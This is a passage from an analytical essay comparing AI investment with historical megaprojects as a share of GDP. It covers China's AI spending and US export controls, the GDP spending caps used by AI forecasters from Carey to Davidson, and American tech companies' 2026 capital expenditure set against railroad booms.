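| Government budget for all science and technology, 2025 | 1,240 | 0.9 |

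These rows overlap, so they can't be added. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) is the source for the second row, and reports that the state planning agency expects 4 trillion yuan of new investment in computing networks over five years. The agency's spokesperson said development relies mainly on companies. Since companies already invest more than 800 billion yuan a year in AI infrastructure, the plan looks more like official approval of existing spending than a new program.

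The plan in the third row might involve more public money. *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* (Virata, 2026) describes it as a state-backed investment. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its data centers would run mostly on Chinese chips. Spread over five years, the plan would cost about 0.3 percent of GDP a year, and some of that spending may already be included in the 4 trillion. The last row, from China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*, covers every field of science.

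Private companies therefore do most of the spending, as in the United States, but they may struggle to keep it up. Revenue from the companies' AI labs covers less than 8 percent of this year's investment. Logan Wright, a co-author of the Rhodium report, expects financing to be "probably more decisive" than chips in the long run, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, has said the company cannot afford to train the largest models. The credit rating agency Moody's is less worried about the cloud companies, citing their large cash reserves, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026).

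A government that wanted a larger program could finance it fairly easily. Spending 1 percent of GDP would mean about 1.4 trillion yuan, or $210 billion, only 50 percent more than companies already invest. But earlier state support for data centers led to a good deal of waste. Wang writes that local officials change posts every three to five years and favor projects that show quick results. Planners intended to put computing in western provinces with cheap power, but many of the more than 500 data center projects proposed in 2023 and 2024 were elsewhere. Many facilities have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity.

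### What export controls stop the money from buying

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These restrictions were already affecting spending before the latest rule. Tencent's investment trended downward in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, according to Rhodium, so the company had money it could not use.

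Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) puts China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS (10^18 FLOP per second) in June 2026. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 2.2 million H100s. Broadcom shipped nearly that much capacity in the third quarter of 2026.

Chinese companies made up for part of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, mostly in Southeast Asia. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop these rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that issued the rule, explained that companies should not be able to use remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments.

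The rule requires a license for advanced chips that a supplier knows will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data center is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

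Training for 100 days on 760 H100s, at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, would use about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023. A company can't avoid the threshold by renting 760 chips in each of several places, because the rule combines data centers that work together as one system. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

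The rule also makes evasion harder by requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It makes substitution harder by limiting how Chinese chip designers can have advanced chips made abroad. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has suspended some Chinese orders as a result, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

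According to the same article, Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 but may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers can't keep up with demand, partly because SMIC has had trouble expanding. People familiar with the plans expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow and Tencent's overall spending to fall. Rhodium's September forecast of more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027 predates the rule and now looks too high.

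The rule is only weeks old, and its effect will depend on enforcement and on how many licenses Washington grants. If Washington enforces it strictly, China will be able to buy few foreign chips with any extra money and will have to spend it on domestic factories. Rhodium expects state investment to concentrate on chips rather than on AI labs in any case. But factories take years to build, and the best equipment for them is also under export controls. In the short run, much of a sudden budget increase would go to higher prices for the same Chinese chips, or to data centers without enough chips to fill them.

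## 2017 to 2023: forecasters turn the precedents into spending ceilings

Between 2018 and 2023, several forecasters used historical shares of GDP to cap spending in their AI forecasting models. They assumed that nobody would spend more than about 1 percent of GDP on a single training run, and cited the Manhattan Project and Apollo as evidence. The largest known run has cost something like 0.002 percent of US GDP, so the ceiling remains untested. Forecasts of how fast costs would rise toward it have had very mixed results.

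### Carey's $200 billion ceiling

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the computing used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every 3.5 months. Carey asked how long anyone could afford that growth.

| Step | Carey's figure |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing per experiment | Tenfold every 0.97 years |
| Fall in the price of computing | Tenfold every 4 to 12 years |
| Growth in the cost of the largest experiment | Tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years |
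| Starting cost in 2018 | $10 million |
| Ceiling for a government | $200 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP |
| Increase from start to ceiling | 20,000-fold, or 4.3 tenfold steps |
| Time to reach the ceiling | 4.9 to 6.0 years |

The starting cost is a rough estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go. The estimate includes trial runs as well as the final one. Carey made a small error in the third step by treating 0.97, the number of years a tenfold increase takes, as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this gives a tenfold increase every 1.05 to 1.3 years and ends the trend four to six months earlier.

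The ceiling is based on the mistaken 1 percent figure for the Manhattan Project. With the correct 0.4 percent, the trend would have reached the ceiling only five to seven months earlier. Carey also set a private ceiling of $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. A government with ten times as much money could keep up with the trend for only about a year longer than a company.

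Carey wanted to show that the trend had to stop, but he did not predict that a government would spend $200 billion. He called his dates upper bounds and noted that growth could end sooner if AI research proved less useful than people hoped.

### A state "runway sprint" at 0.4 percent

*Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 workshop paper by Levin and Maas, considered when a government would want to spend so much on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches humans in every cognitive domain. They argued that money helps little until researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and divided the remaining work into parts that many teams can tackle at once. Even if the United States had spent 40 percent of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, they wrote, it probably still would have had no bomb by 1935.

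Levin and Maas described AGI as being on a "runway" once the remaining problems were mostly engineering, at which point a government might rush to build it. They based the scale of that effort on the peak years of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which each took about 0.4 percent of GDP, or roughly $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. International science projects had cost far less. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build, and the ITER fusion reactor was expected to average just under $2 billion a year. Levin and Maas attributed the difference to those projects' lack of geopolitical urgency.

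Of the estimates from these years, Levin and Maas's uses the precedents most consistently, because it uses the annual cost of whole programs to estimate the annual cost of another whole program. But both precedents succeeded, and a government can misjudge when such a program has become feasible. They gave the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US military's research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 without coming close to AGI.

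They doubted that the field had reached the runway by 2020, partly because no AI lab had yet secured even a few billion dollars a year. They also thought private companies could not afford a sprint.

### Cotra's cap of 1 percent on a single run

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, did the most to establish 1 percent of GDP as a standard assumption. Cotra estimated when someone could afford the computing needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. That date depends on the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms, and how much a developer is willing to spend on one training run.

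Cotra assumed a training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, which required spending to double about every six months from 2020. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the reasoning for later years. The largest technology companies each held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and were worth close to $1 trillion. They might borrow 10 to 50 percent of that value, so by 2040 one could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train transformative AI. The project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computing for the final training run, leaving about $100 billion for that computing.

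Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.26 years. Cotra rounded this to two years, and the template for the model uses that figure, but Hadshar's later comparison lists 2.5. The doubling time affects how soon spending reaches Cotra's cap, which is 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy, or about $240 billion in 2025 at 2020 prices, and grows by 3 percent a year. With a two-year doubling time, the cost of the largest training run grows by 41 percent a year, so its ratio to the cap rises by about 37 percent a year. The cost starts at 1/240 of the cap and reaches it after a little over 17 years.

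| Doubling time | Cost of the largest run in 2040 | Year it reaches 1 percent of GDP | Year it would reach 0.4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $181 billion | 2042 | 2039 |
| 2.26 years | $100 billion | 2045 | 2041 |
| 2.5 years | $64 billion | 2047 | 2043 |

These dates assume that spending keeps doubling until it reaches the cap. According to the 2021 review *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra's model uses curves that flatten gradually, so spending would approach the cap more slowly than the table suggests.

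### Where Cotra's 1 percent came from

Cotra put cumulative spending on the Manhattan Project at about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP over five years, and on Apollo at about 3.6 percent over its four peak years. These shares average 0.34 percent and 0.9 percent a year, so a cap of 1 percent is slightly above Apollo's annual average and about three times the Manhattan Project's.

Both figures look too high. The Manhattan Project's cost reaches 1.7 percent only when divided by GDP in 1941, before the project began. NASA's payments in its four most expensive years add up to about 2.8 percent of GDP, and Apollo's direct funding to about half of that. Dividing NASA's appropriations for fiscal 1964 to 1967 by 1961 GDP does give 3.6 percent, so Cotra may have used GDP from the start of each program, which would exaggerate the burden.

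A larger problem is that the cap covers only the computing for one training run, while the precedents are whole programs. If a project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, a run at the cap implies a project costing 2 to 10 percent of a year's GDP. In total, the Manhattan Project cost about 1 percent of a year's GDP and Apollo about 3 percent. Most of the implied range is above both, although Cotra expected AI to be worth more, economically and strategically, than either.

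One reader objected that large AI developers are multinational companies, whose fortunes depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. World GDP is about four times US GDP, so using it would allow spending to double twice more, which would take four years at Cotra's pace. The reader added that a company does not have to pay for pensions or an army and might devote more of its resources to AI than a state could, although it has far less money. Cotra had considered world GDP but thought that cooperation would be weaker across the world than within something the size of a nation, so the right percentage would be lower. National GDP also offered more precedents. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves the choice between national and world GDP to judgment.

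Later forecasters adopted the figure without much new historical evidence. *Transformative AI and Compute* repeats it, citing both Carey and Cotra. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) follows Cotra in using 1 percent of US GDP, by then $233 billion, as its threshold. The most expensive training run in its data was Google's Minerva, at $3.27 million in June 2022. Costs across all the systems in the study had been rising about threefold a year, and at that pace the largest run would cross the threshold in 2032. The study's best guess was 2040, with a 90 percent range from 2033 to 2062, based on an expected slowdown to a tenfold increase every five years.

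If costs had kept growing on the faster trend, they would soon have passed any plausible limit. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, warned in 2023 that the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than US GDP by the mid-2030s. He told Fortune (2024) that to justify spending 1 percent of GDP on one training run, "the capabilities need to be quite good."

### The forecasters who expected far less

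The lowest forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. About 30 of them answered the question on the cost of the largest AI experiment. According to Hadshar, their median forecast for the end of 2024 was $35 million, and their forecasts for 2050 implied that the cost would double every 8.4 years.

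At that rate, the largest experiment in 2050 would cost only about $300 million. Even the high end of the range, $70 million in 2024 and a doubling every 6.7 years, gives about $1 billion in 2050, the amount Cotra had expected for 2025. If the median path continued, spending would not reach 1 percent of US GDP until the 2190s.

Many participants started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, whereas those with higher forecasts looked at company budgets and past megaprojects. The first group pointed out that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years and that technology companies were cutting budgets. They also thought a shortage of training text would keep models small. One team cited Carey's article and reasoned that his trend would have reached $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, which was plainly unaffordable. This turned Carey's ceiling into an argument for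 low forecasts, but costs can still rise a hundredfold even if the trend has to slow down.

Cotra's model gave a 46 percent chance that someone could afford the computing for transformative AI by 2050 with her own inputs, and about 20 percent with the superforecasters' median inputs. Hadshar found that spending growth accounted for more of the gap than any other input. The superforecasters themselves were even more skeptical, since most would probably have rejected other parts of the model.

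### Davidson's ceiling of 1 percent of world GDP

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), also written for Open Philanthropy, Davidson extended Cotra's model to estimate how quickly AI would go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. He expected spending to accelerate at "wake-up," the point when companies and governments recognize how much AI could be worth. In the model, this happens once AI can readily automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks.

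After wake-up, spending on the largest run grows because its share of the world's AI computing doubles or triples each year, up to a limit, and because total spending on chips doubles about every three years. Davidson thought this doubling was roughly as fast as the industry could expand. His full *Takeoff speeds report* derives the pace from three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Annual growth observed (percent) | Range Davidson drew from it (percent) | Midpoint (percent) |
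|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions output in World War II | 20 to 45 | 20 to 30 | 25 |
| Revenue of the chipmaker TSMC | 14 to 29 | 15 to 30 | 22.5 |
| Time needed to build a chip factory | 14 to 35 | 10 to 25 | 17.5 |
| Average of the midpoints | | | about 22 |

American munitions output grew by as much as 80 percent a year, but from a very low base. Davidson chose a lower range for chips because their supply chain is more complicated and because countries at war could refit existing factories, while the most advanced chips can't be made that way. The wartime evidence makes little difference to his estimates, since without it the average would be 20 percent and the doubling time about three and a half years. Davidson described his estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data."

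He based his ceiling on wages rather than on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. About 60 percent of GDP goes to wages, and he reasoned that if AI did the work of human brains, the world might pay a comparable share to rent chips. He reduced this to 10 percent to allow for other costs. He then assumed that one run could use at most a tenth of the world's computing, for example 30 percent of it for four months. This gave a ceiling of 1 percent of world GDP, or about $1 trillion, four times Cotra's cap. A footnote in the full report still gives 3 percent, apparently left over from an earlier assumption that chips would take 30 percent of world GDP, which shows how loosely the evidence constrains the number.

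Davidson guessed that the largest run in 2030 would cost about $4 billion. If wake-up came that year and the run's share of world computing could still grow tenfold, tripling each year, the cost would reach about $64 billion in 2032. It would then rise with total chip spending and reach the ceiling around 2048. If the share could grow a hundredfold, the cost would reach the ceiling around 2036. Both dates ignore AI's effect on economic growth, which the model includes. In Davidson's simulations, AGI usually arrives before any run becomes that expensive, so the exact ceiling seldom matters.

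### How the forecasts compare with actual costs

Companies rarely say what a training run costs, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To convert FLOP to dollars, it divides the total by the FLOP one chip performs in an hour and multiplies the result by the hourly price of a chip. For H100s at 40 percent utilization and an assumed rent of $2 an hour, Grok 4's run comes to 350 million chip-hours, or about $700 million. A company that owns its chips would pay less.

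This is consistent with Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data to track the cost of the most expensive training run to date. As of July 2026, the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

| Forecast | Predicted cost of the largest run | Estimated cost of known runs |
|---|---|---|
| Carey | $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, if the trend continued | Tens of millions in 2023 |
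| Cotra | $1 billion in 2025 | About $0.7 billion for Grok 4, released in 2025 |
| Tournament superforecasters | $35 million by the end of 2024 | Already higher in 2023 |
| Tournament superforecasters | About $300 million in 2050 (implied) | Probably higher by 2025 |
| Epoch AI's 2023 study | $380 million in 2025 | About $0.7 billion for Grok 4 |
| Davidson | $4 billion in 2030 | Not yet due |

Carey was right that the trend could not last, but cost does not seem to have ended it. Growth slowed when the largest runs still cost a tiny fraction of what even a company could pay. Eight years later, the most expensive known run is still far below his $20 billion ceiling for private spending.

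The superforecasters did worst. Training costs passed their forecast for 2024 within months of the tournament, and known runs have probably passed the level they expected for 2050, about 25 years early. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was close, although Cotra had come to doubt it in 2022 after technology stocks fell. It may even have been correct, because it covered the cost of all runs, including those that companies keep secret. Epoch AI's best guess was also good, and much closer than the $60 million that the study got for early 2025 by extending its trend.

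The true record may be well above $700 million, since the database covers only some models. Jeetu Patel, president of the network equipment maker Cisco, said that training a frontier model now costs $3 billion to $5 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* (2026). He did not explain the figure, which may include research and failed experiments as well as the final run. If a single run costs that much, costs have already reached the level that Davidson expected in 2030.

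Estimates of recent growth differ too. The tenfold rise in cost since GPT-4 works out to about one doubling a year, much slower than the rate reported in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024). Cost growth may have slowed, or the data may be missing the most expensive recent runs. Even one doubling a year is twice as fast as Cotra assumed for the years after 2025. If costs doubled every year from $700 million in 2025, the largest run would reach 1 percent of US GDP around 2034, compared with around 2044 if they doubled every two years, as Cotra assumed. The date depends more on the growth rate than on the ceiling, since lowering the ceiling from 1 to 0.4 percent brings it forward by only one to three years.

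A ceiling on one run is also a poor guide to a developer's total spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, half the annual budget that Levin and Maas imagined for a state sprint and thought no private company could afford.

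## 2024 to 2026: plans for a national AI project, and private spending above the old peaks

Four American technology companies expect to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, or about 2.2 percent of US GDP. A year earlier, Berg and Ho put the size of a national AI project at 0.4 to 0.8 percent of GDP, the peak shares of the Manhattan Project and NASA. Each of the four companies now spends at least 0.4 percent of GDP.

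### Aschenbrenner's precedents for $1 trillion a year

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected that total AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3 percent of GDP. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he listed precedents to show that other societies had invested on this scale. The third column below converts his figures into annual shares.

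| Precedent | Aschenbrenner's figure | Annual share of GDP (percent) | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Apollo | 0.4 percent of GDP each | 0.4 in the peak year | Government |
| US telecom networks, 1996 to 2001 | Nearly $1 trillion in 2024 dollars | About 1 on average | Companies |
| British railways, 1841 to 1850 | About 40 percent of GDP, cumulative | About 4 on average | Companies |
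| US borrowing in World War II | Over 60 percent of GDP, cumulative | Over 15 on average, if spread over four years | Government |
| All investment in China, past two decades | Over 40 percent of GDP a year | Over 40 | Companies, households and government |

The list mixes annual and cumulative shares, which makes the British railways look ten times larger than they should relative to the Manhattan Project. The Chinese figure includes every apartment block and factory in the country, so it is a poor guide to how much investment one technology can attract. The telecom and railway booms are the best comparisons because companies paid for them in the hope of profit, and they support a range of 1 to 4 percent of GDP a year.

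Aschenbrenner's 3 percent is a mismatched comparison, because he divided projected worldwide AI investment by American GDP. The projected $1 trillion is under 1 percent of world GDP.

He got to $1 trillion by assuming that investment would roughly double every year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure equals a quarter of today's US GDP, and he estimated that the chips would need as much electricity as the United States now generates. He expected companies to keep investing as long as AI revenue kept growing, but thought that a single $1 trillion training cluster might take "a national consortium."

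### The commission's call for a Manhattan-like program

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to make the project a national priority. The original Manhattan Project got its steel and machine tools through similar priority ratings.

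The commission named no budget, so its comparison was more about urgency and organization than a share of GDP. A freelance journalist criticized its reasoning in the Obsolete Newsletter, calling the evidence for such a race "threadbare."

Federal spending on AI has stayed far below the Manhattan Project's scale. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies committed just over $5 billion in July 2026 to the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Energy Department that uses AI to speed up research. Even if the agencies spent all of it in one year, it would be 0.015 percent of GDP, about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

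### Epoch AI's estimate of what a national project could train

Berg and Ho gave the commission's idea a budget. They imagined the US government starting a project that would bring private companies' chips under one organization and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA did at its peak. They then asked how large a training run the project could complete by the end of 2027. They were not predicting that the government would start such a project.

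Their first method is the formula described earlier, applied to three years of hardware purchases and one run of 100 days.

| Step | At 0.4 percent of GDP | At 0.8 percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $122 billion | $244 billion |
| Annual hardware purchases (80 percent) | $98 billion | $195 billion |
| Chips after three years, in H100-equivalents | about 9 million | about 17 million |
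| Run at 40 percent utilization, 16-bit numbers | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | 6 × 10^28 FLOP |
| The same run with 8-bit numbers | 6 × 10^28 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

Berg and Ho's second method extrapolates the growth of Nvidia's sales instead of using the precedents. They project that American buyers would spend an average of $230 billion a year on AI hardware, which would give the country 27 million H100-equivalents. They estimate that a training run on all of these would use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, but their other assumptions give a little under 2 × 10^29, which happens to match their headline figure.

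A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be nearly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. At the usual pace of growth, companies would reach that scale around the end of the decade, so the project would get there about two years sooner. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the companies' chips would alone give the largest project four to five times as much computing power.

They acknowledge several weaknesses. A war over Taiwan might lead a government to start such a project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Developers also have to test new methods at intermediate sizes before a very large run, and more money can't shorten these tests. The calculation also leaves out the higher prices that such large orders would cause.

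### Why 7.4 gigawatts is too low

Berg and Ho calculate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 GW. They conclude that power would not hold the project back much, because developers already planned 8.8 GW of new gas-fired plants for 2027. The government could put the project's orders first under the Defense Production Act. They compare this priority to the Manhattan Project's AAA rating.

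The 7.4 GW comes from a footnote with four steps.

1. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10,200 watts. With 10 percent more for cooling and other losses, that is about 1,400 watts per chip.
2. At that rate, 27 million chips would need 38 GW.
3. Newer chips do more computing per watt. An improvement of 40 percent a year cuts the total to about 18.5 GW.
4. Multiplying by the 40 percent utilization gives 7.4 GW.

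The last step is a mistake. Utilization refers to arithmetic speed, and a chip at 40 percent utilization still draws most of its rated power because it is also moving data and waiting for other chips. The average draw might be below 18.5 GW, perhaps 15 GW, but the site would still need enough capacity for the peaks.

A working data center supports the higher estimate of 18.5 GW. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts in December 2025. That is about 2,000 watts per chip. Each chip is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the site uses about 800 watts per H100-equivalent. The 18.5 GW estimate allows 690 watts per H100-equivalent, and the 7.4 GW estimate allows only 270.

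The correction weakens the conclusion about power without overturning the estimate. The 8.8 GW of planned gas plants would support a little under half of the chips, enough for a training run of about 10^29 FLOP, more than 4,000 times GPT-4's. Putting all the chips on one site looks harder. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the largest had about 100,000 H100s. At that pace, the largest site would have about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, less than a fifth of what the project would need.

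### Company spending in 2026 and 2027

Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets such as data centers, chips and power plants. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the 2026 capital expenditure that the four largest spenders expected at the start of the year and in October.

| Company | January forecast ($ billion) | October forecast ($ billion) | October forecast as a share of US GDP (percent) |
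|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 0.67 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | about 0.6 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 | 0.5 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 | 2.2 |

In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. That is an annual rate of about 2.5 percent of GDP. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's chief financial officer told analysts demand still exceeded supply.

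None of the four has given a total for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites an S&P Global analyst who puts spending on technology infrastructure at $404 billion in 2025, $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. If GDP grows by 5 percent, the 2027 figure would be about 3.5 percent of GDP.

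Aschenbrenner's projection for 2027 therefore looks about right, and his $500 billion for 2026 was too low. His path to $8 trillion requires spending to keep doubling, but on the S&P figures it nearly doubled in 2026 and will rise by only about half in 2027.

### Why the same boom is 0.8 or 2 percent of GDP

Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the biggest American technology companies would spend some $670 billion on computing clusters that year, or about 2 percent of US GDP. Three days earlier, Epoch AI had published *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, in which Juniewicz (2026) put investment in AI data centers, computing hardware and networking at about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter.

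*The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) finds that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested about $150 billion in that same first quarter, also about 2 percent of GDP, so timing does not explain the difference.

About half of the gap arises because the companies' accounts cover spending worldwide, while the Epoch AI figure covers only the United States. In its notes on method, Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of the large cloud companies' investment is made in the United States, which would reduce the 2 percent figure to 1.4 percent.

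Most of the remaining difference comes from what each figure includes. The companies report everything they build, including Amazon's warehouses. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion. Epoch AI starts from national statistics and tries to isolate AI spending. For computers, the largest category, it extends the 2015 to 2022 trend and counts only the spending above it. Without that subtraction, investment in computing infrastructure was about 1.5 percent of GDP, up from an average of 0.7 percent before the boom.

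A rough calculation connects the two figures. By Klein's numbers, the five companies invested about 0.5 percent of GDP before the boom, and 70 percent of that is 0.35 percent of GDP.

| Measure, first quarter of 2026 | Share of US GDP (percent) |
|---|---|
| Five companies' investment worldwide | about 2 |
| The part in the United States | about 1.4 |
| The American part above the pre-boom level | just over 1 |
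| Epoch AI's estimate | about 0.8 |

The small remainder could come from warehouses, or from companies recording purchases at different times than the government does. Some errors are in the opposite direction. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that the large companies increasingly lease data centers, so their capital expenditure leaves out a growing part of the boom.

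Both figures include imports, so imports explain none of the gap. When an American company installs a server from Taiwan, the national accounts count it in full as American investment. Statisticians then subtract it as an import when they calculate GDP. That subtraction limits the boom's contribution to growth, and Soto and colleagues find that it offset much of the investment in quarters when computer imports jumped.

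The narrower figure, 0.8 percent, is better for comparison with Apollo or the highways, because those programs spent their money mainly at home and the 2 percent figure includes a lot of business unrelated to AI. But it is already out of date, because the four largest companies' quarterly investment rose by more than half between the first and third quarters. If AI investment in the United States grew in proportion, it is now about 1.2 percent of GDP, three times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

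The companies also buy more hardware than an Apollo-sized project would have. If 70 percent of their 2026 spending is in the United States and 65 percent of that goes to servers and networking, as at Google, they will spend about $330 billion on this equipment there, compared with $195 billion a year for Berg and Ho's project. Some of the servers do ordinary cloud work, and the rest are divided among several competing companies that use them to serve customers as well as train models. That helps explain why the largest known training run is still only about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

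### Railroads, the larger private boom

Private investors have put larger shares of GDP into a new technology before. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) reports that American railroad investment rose from 0.2 percent of GDP in 1830 to a peak of 2.6 percent in 1854. That peak comes from a study of the years before the Civil War, and later booms were bigger. *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026) reports that railroad construction averaged about 2.5 percent of GDP through the 1870s and 1880s and came close to 5 percent in the early 1870s.

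AI spending within the United States, as a share of GDP, is about half of the railroads' long-run average. Ahamed, a financial historian, compares these railroad shares with AI spending of 2 to 3 percent of GDP. The two booms look equal in his comparison because his AI figure covers the companies' spending worldwide, while the railroad figures cover construction in the United States.

The Council of Economic Advisers makes a looser comparison between railroad investment as a share of GDP and a finding that AI investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in early 2025. The AI figure measures a contribution to growth rather than a level of investment, and the council acknowledges in a footnote that its staff could not find the same statistic for railroads.

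Bonds paid for more than three-quarters of railroad construction, and many of the buyers were European. In the early 1870s the banker Jay Cooke promised to raise $100 million for a second transcontinental line, but he had raised only $14 million by the start of 1873 and began lending the railroad his own depositors' money. His bank failed that September. Within two years a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest, and construction of new lines had nearly halted. Construction later recovered, but Ahamed counts three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896.

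Technology companies had a large advantage at the start of the AI boom because they could pay for it from profits, but that advantage is shrinking. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion for the four companies over the past year, from $209 billion the year before, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, invested 121 percent of its operating cash flow that quarter and sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. The spending increases expected for 2027 will therefore depend much more on lenders and shareholders.

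AI equipment also wears out faster than railroad track. Google expects its servers to last six years, so it must soon replace much of what it is buying now. A railroad that went bankrupt in 1873 usually left a line that another company could run for decades. An AI company that failed would leave buildings and power connections of lasting value, but it would have spent most of its money on chips that age quickly.

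### What remains of the 1 percent ceiling

One percent of GDP has not held as a limit on what a country will invest in AI each year. The largest companies' worldwide investment reached that level in early 2025, and AI investment within the United States has probably passed it since. Private investors had already sustained railroad investment at 2.5 percent of GDP for two decades, though with repeated crashes.

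The earlier forecasters' caps mostly applied to a single training run, and those caps remain untested. The boom makes them easier to reach, since Amazon alone now invests $220 billion in a year, more than the $200 billion that Carey thought a government might spend on one experiment. But Amazon spreads that money over hundreds of buildings and millions of customers, and would need a very good reason to spend it all on one model.

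The private AI boom is weaker evidence of how much governments would spend. Investors fund data centers because they expect a return, and they can stop when they no longer expect one, whereas taxpayers can't choose to stop paying. The companies' spending therefore doesn't suggest that Congress would approve 1 percent of GDP for AI.

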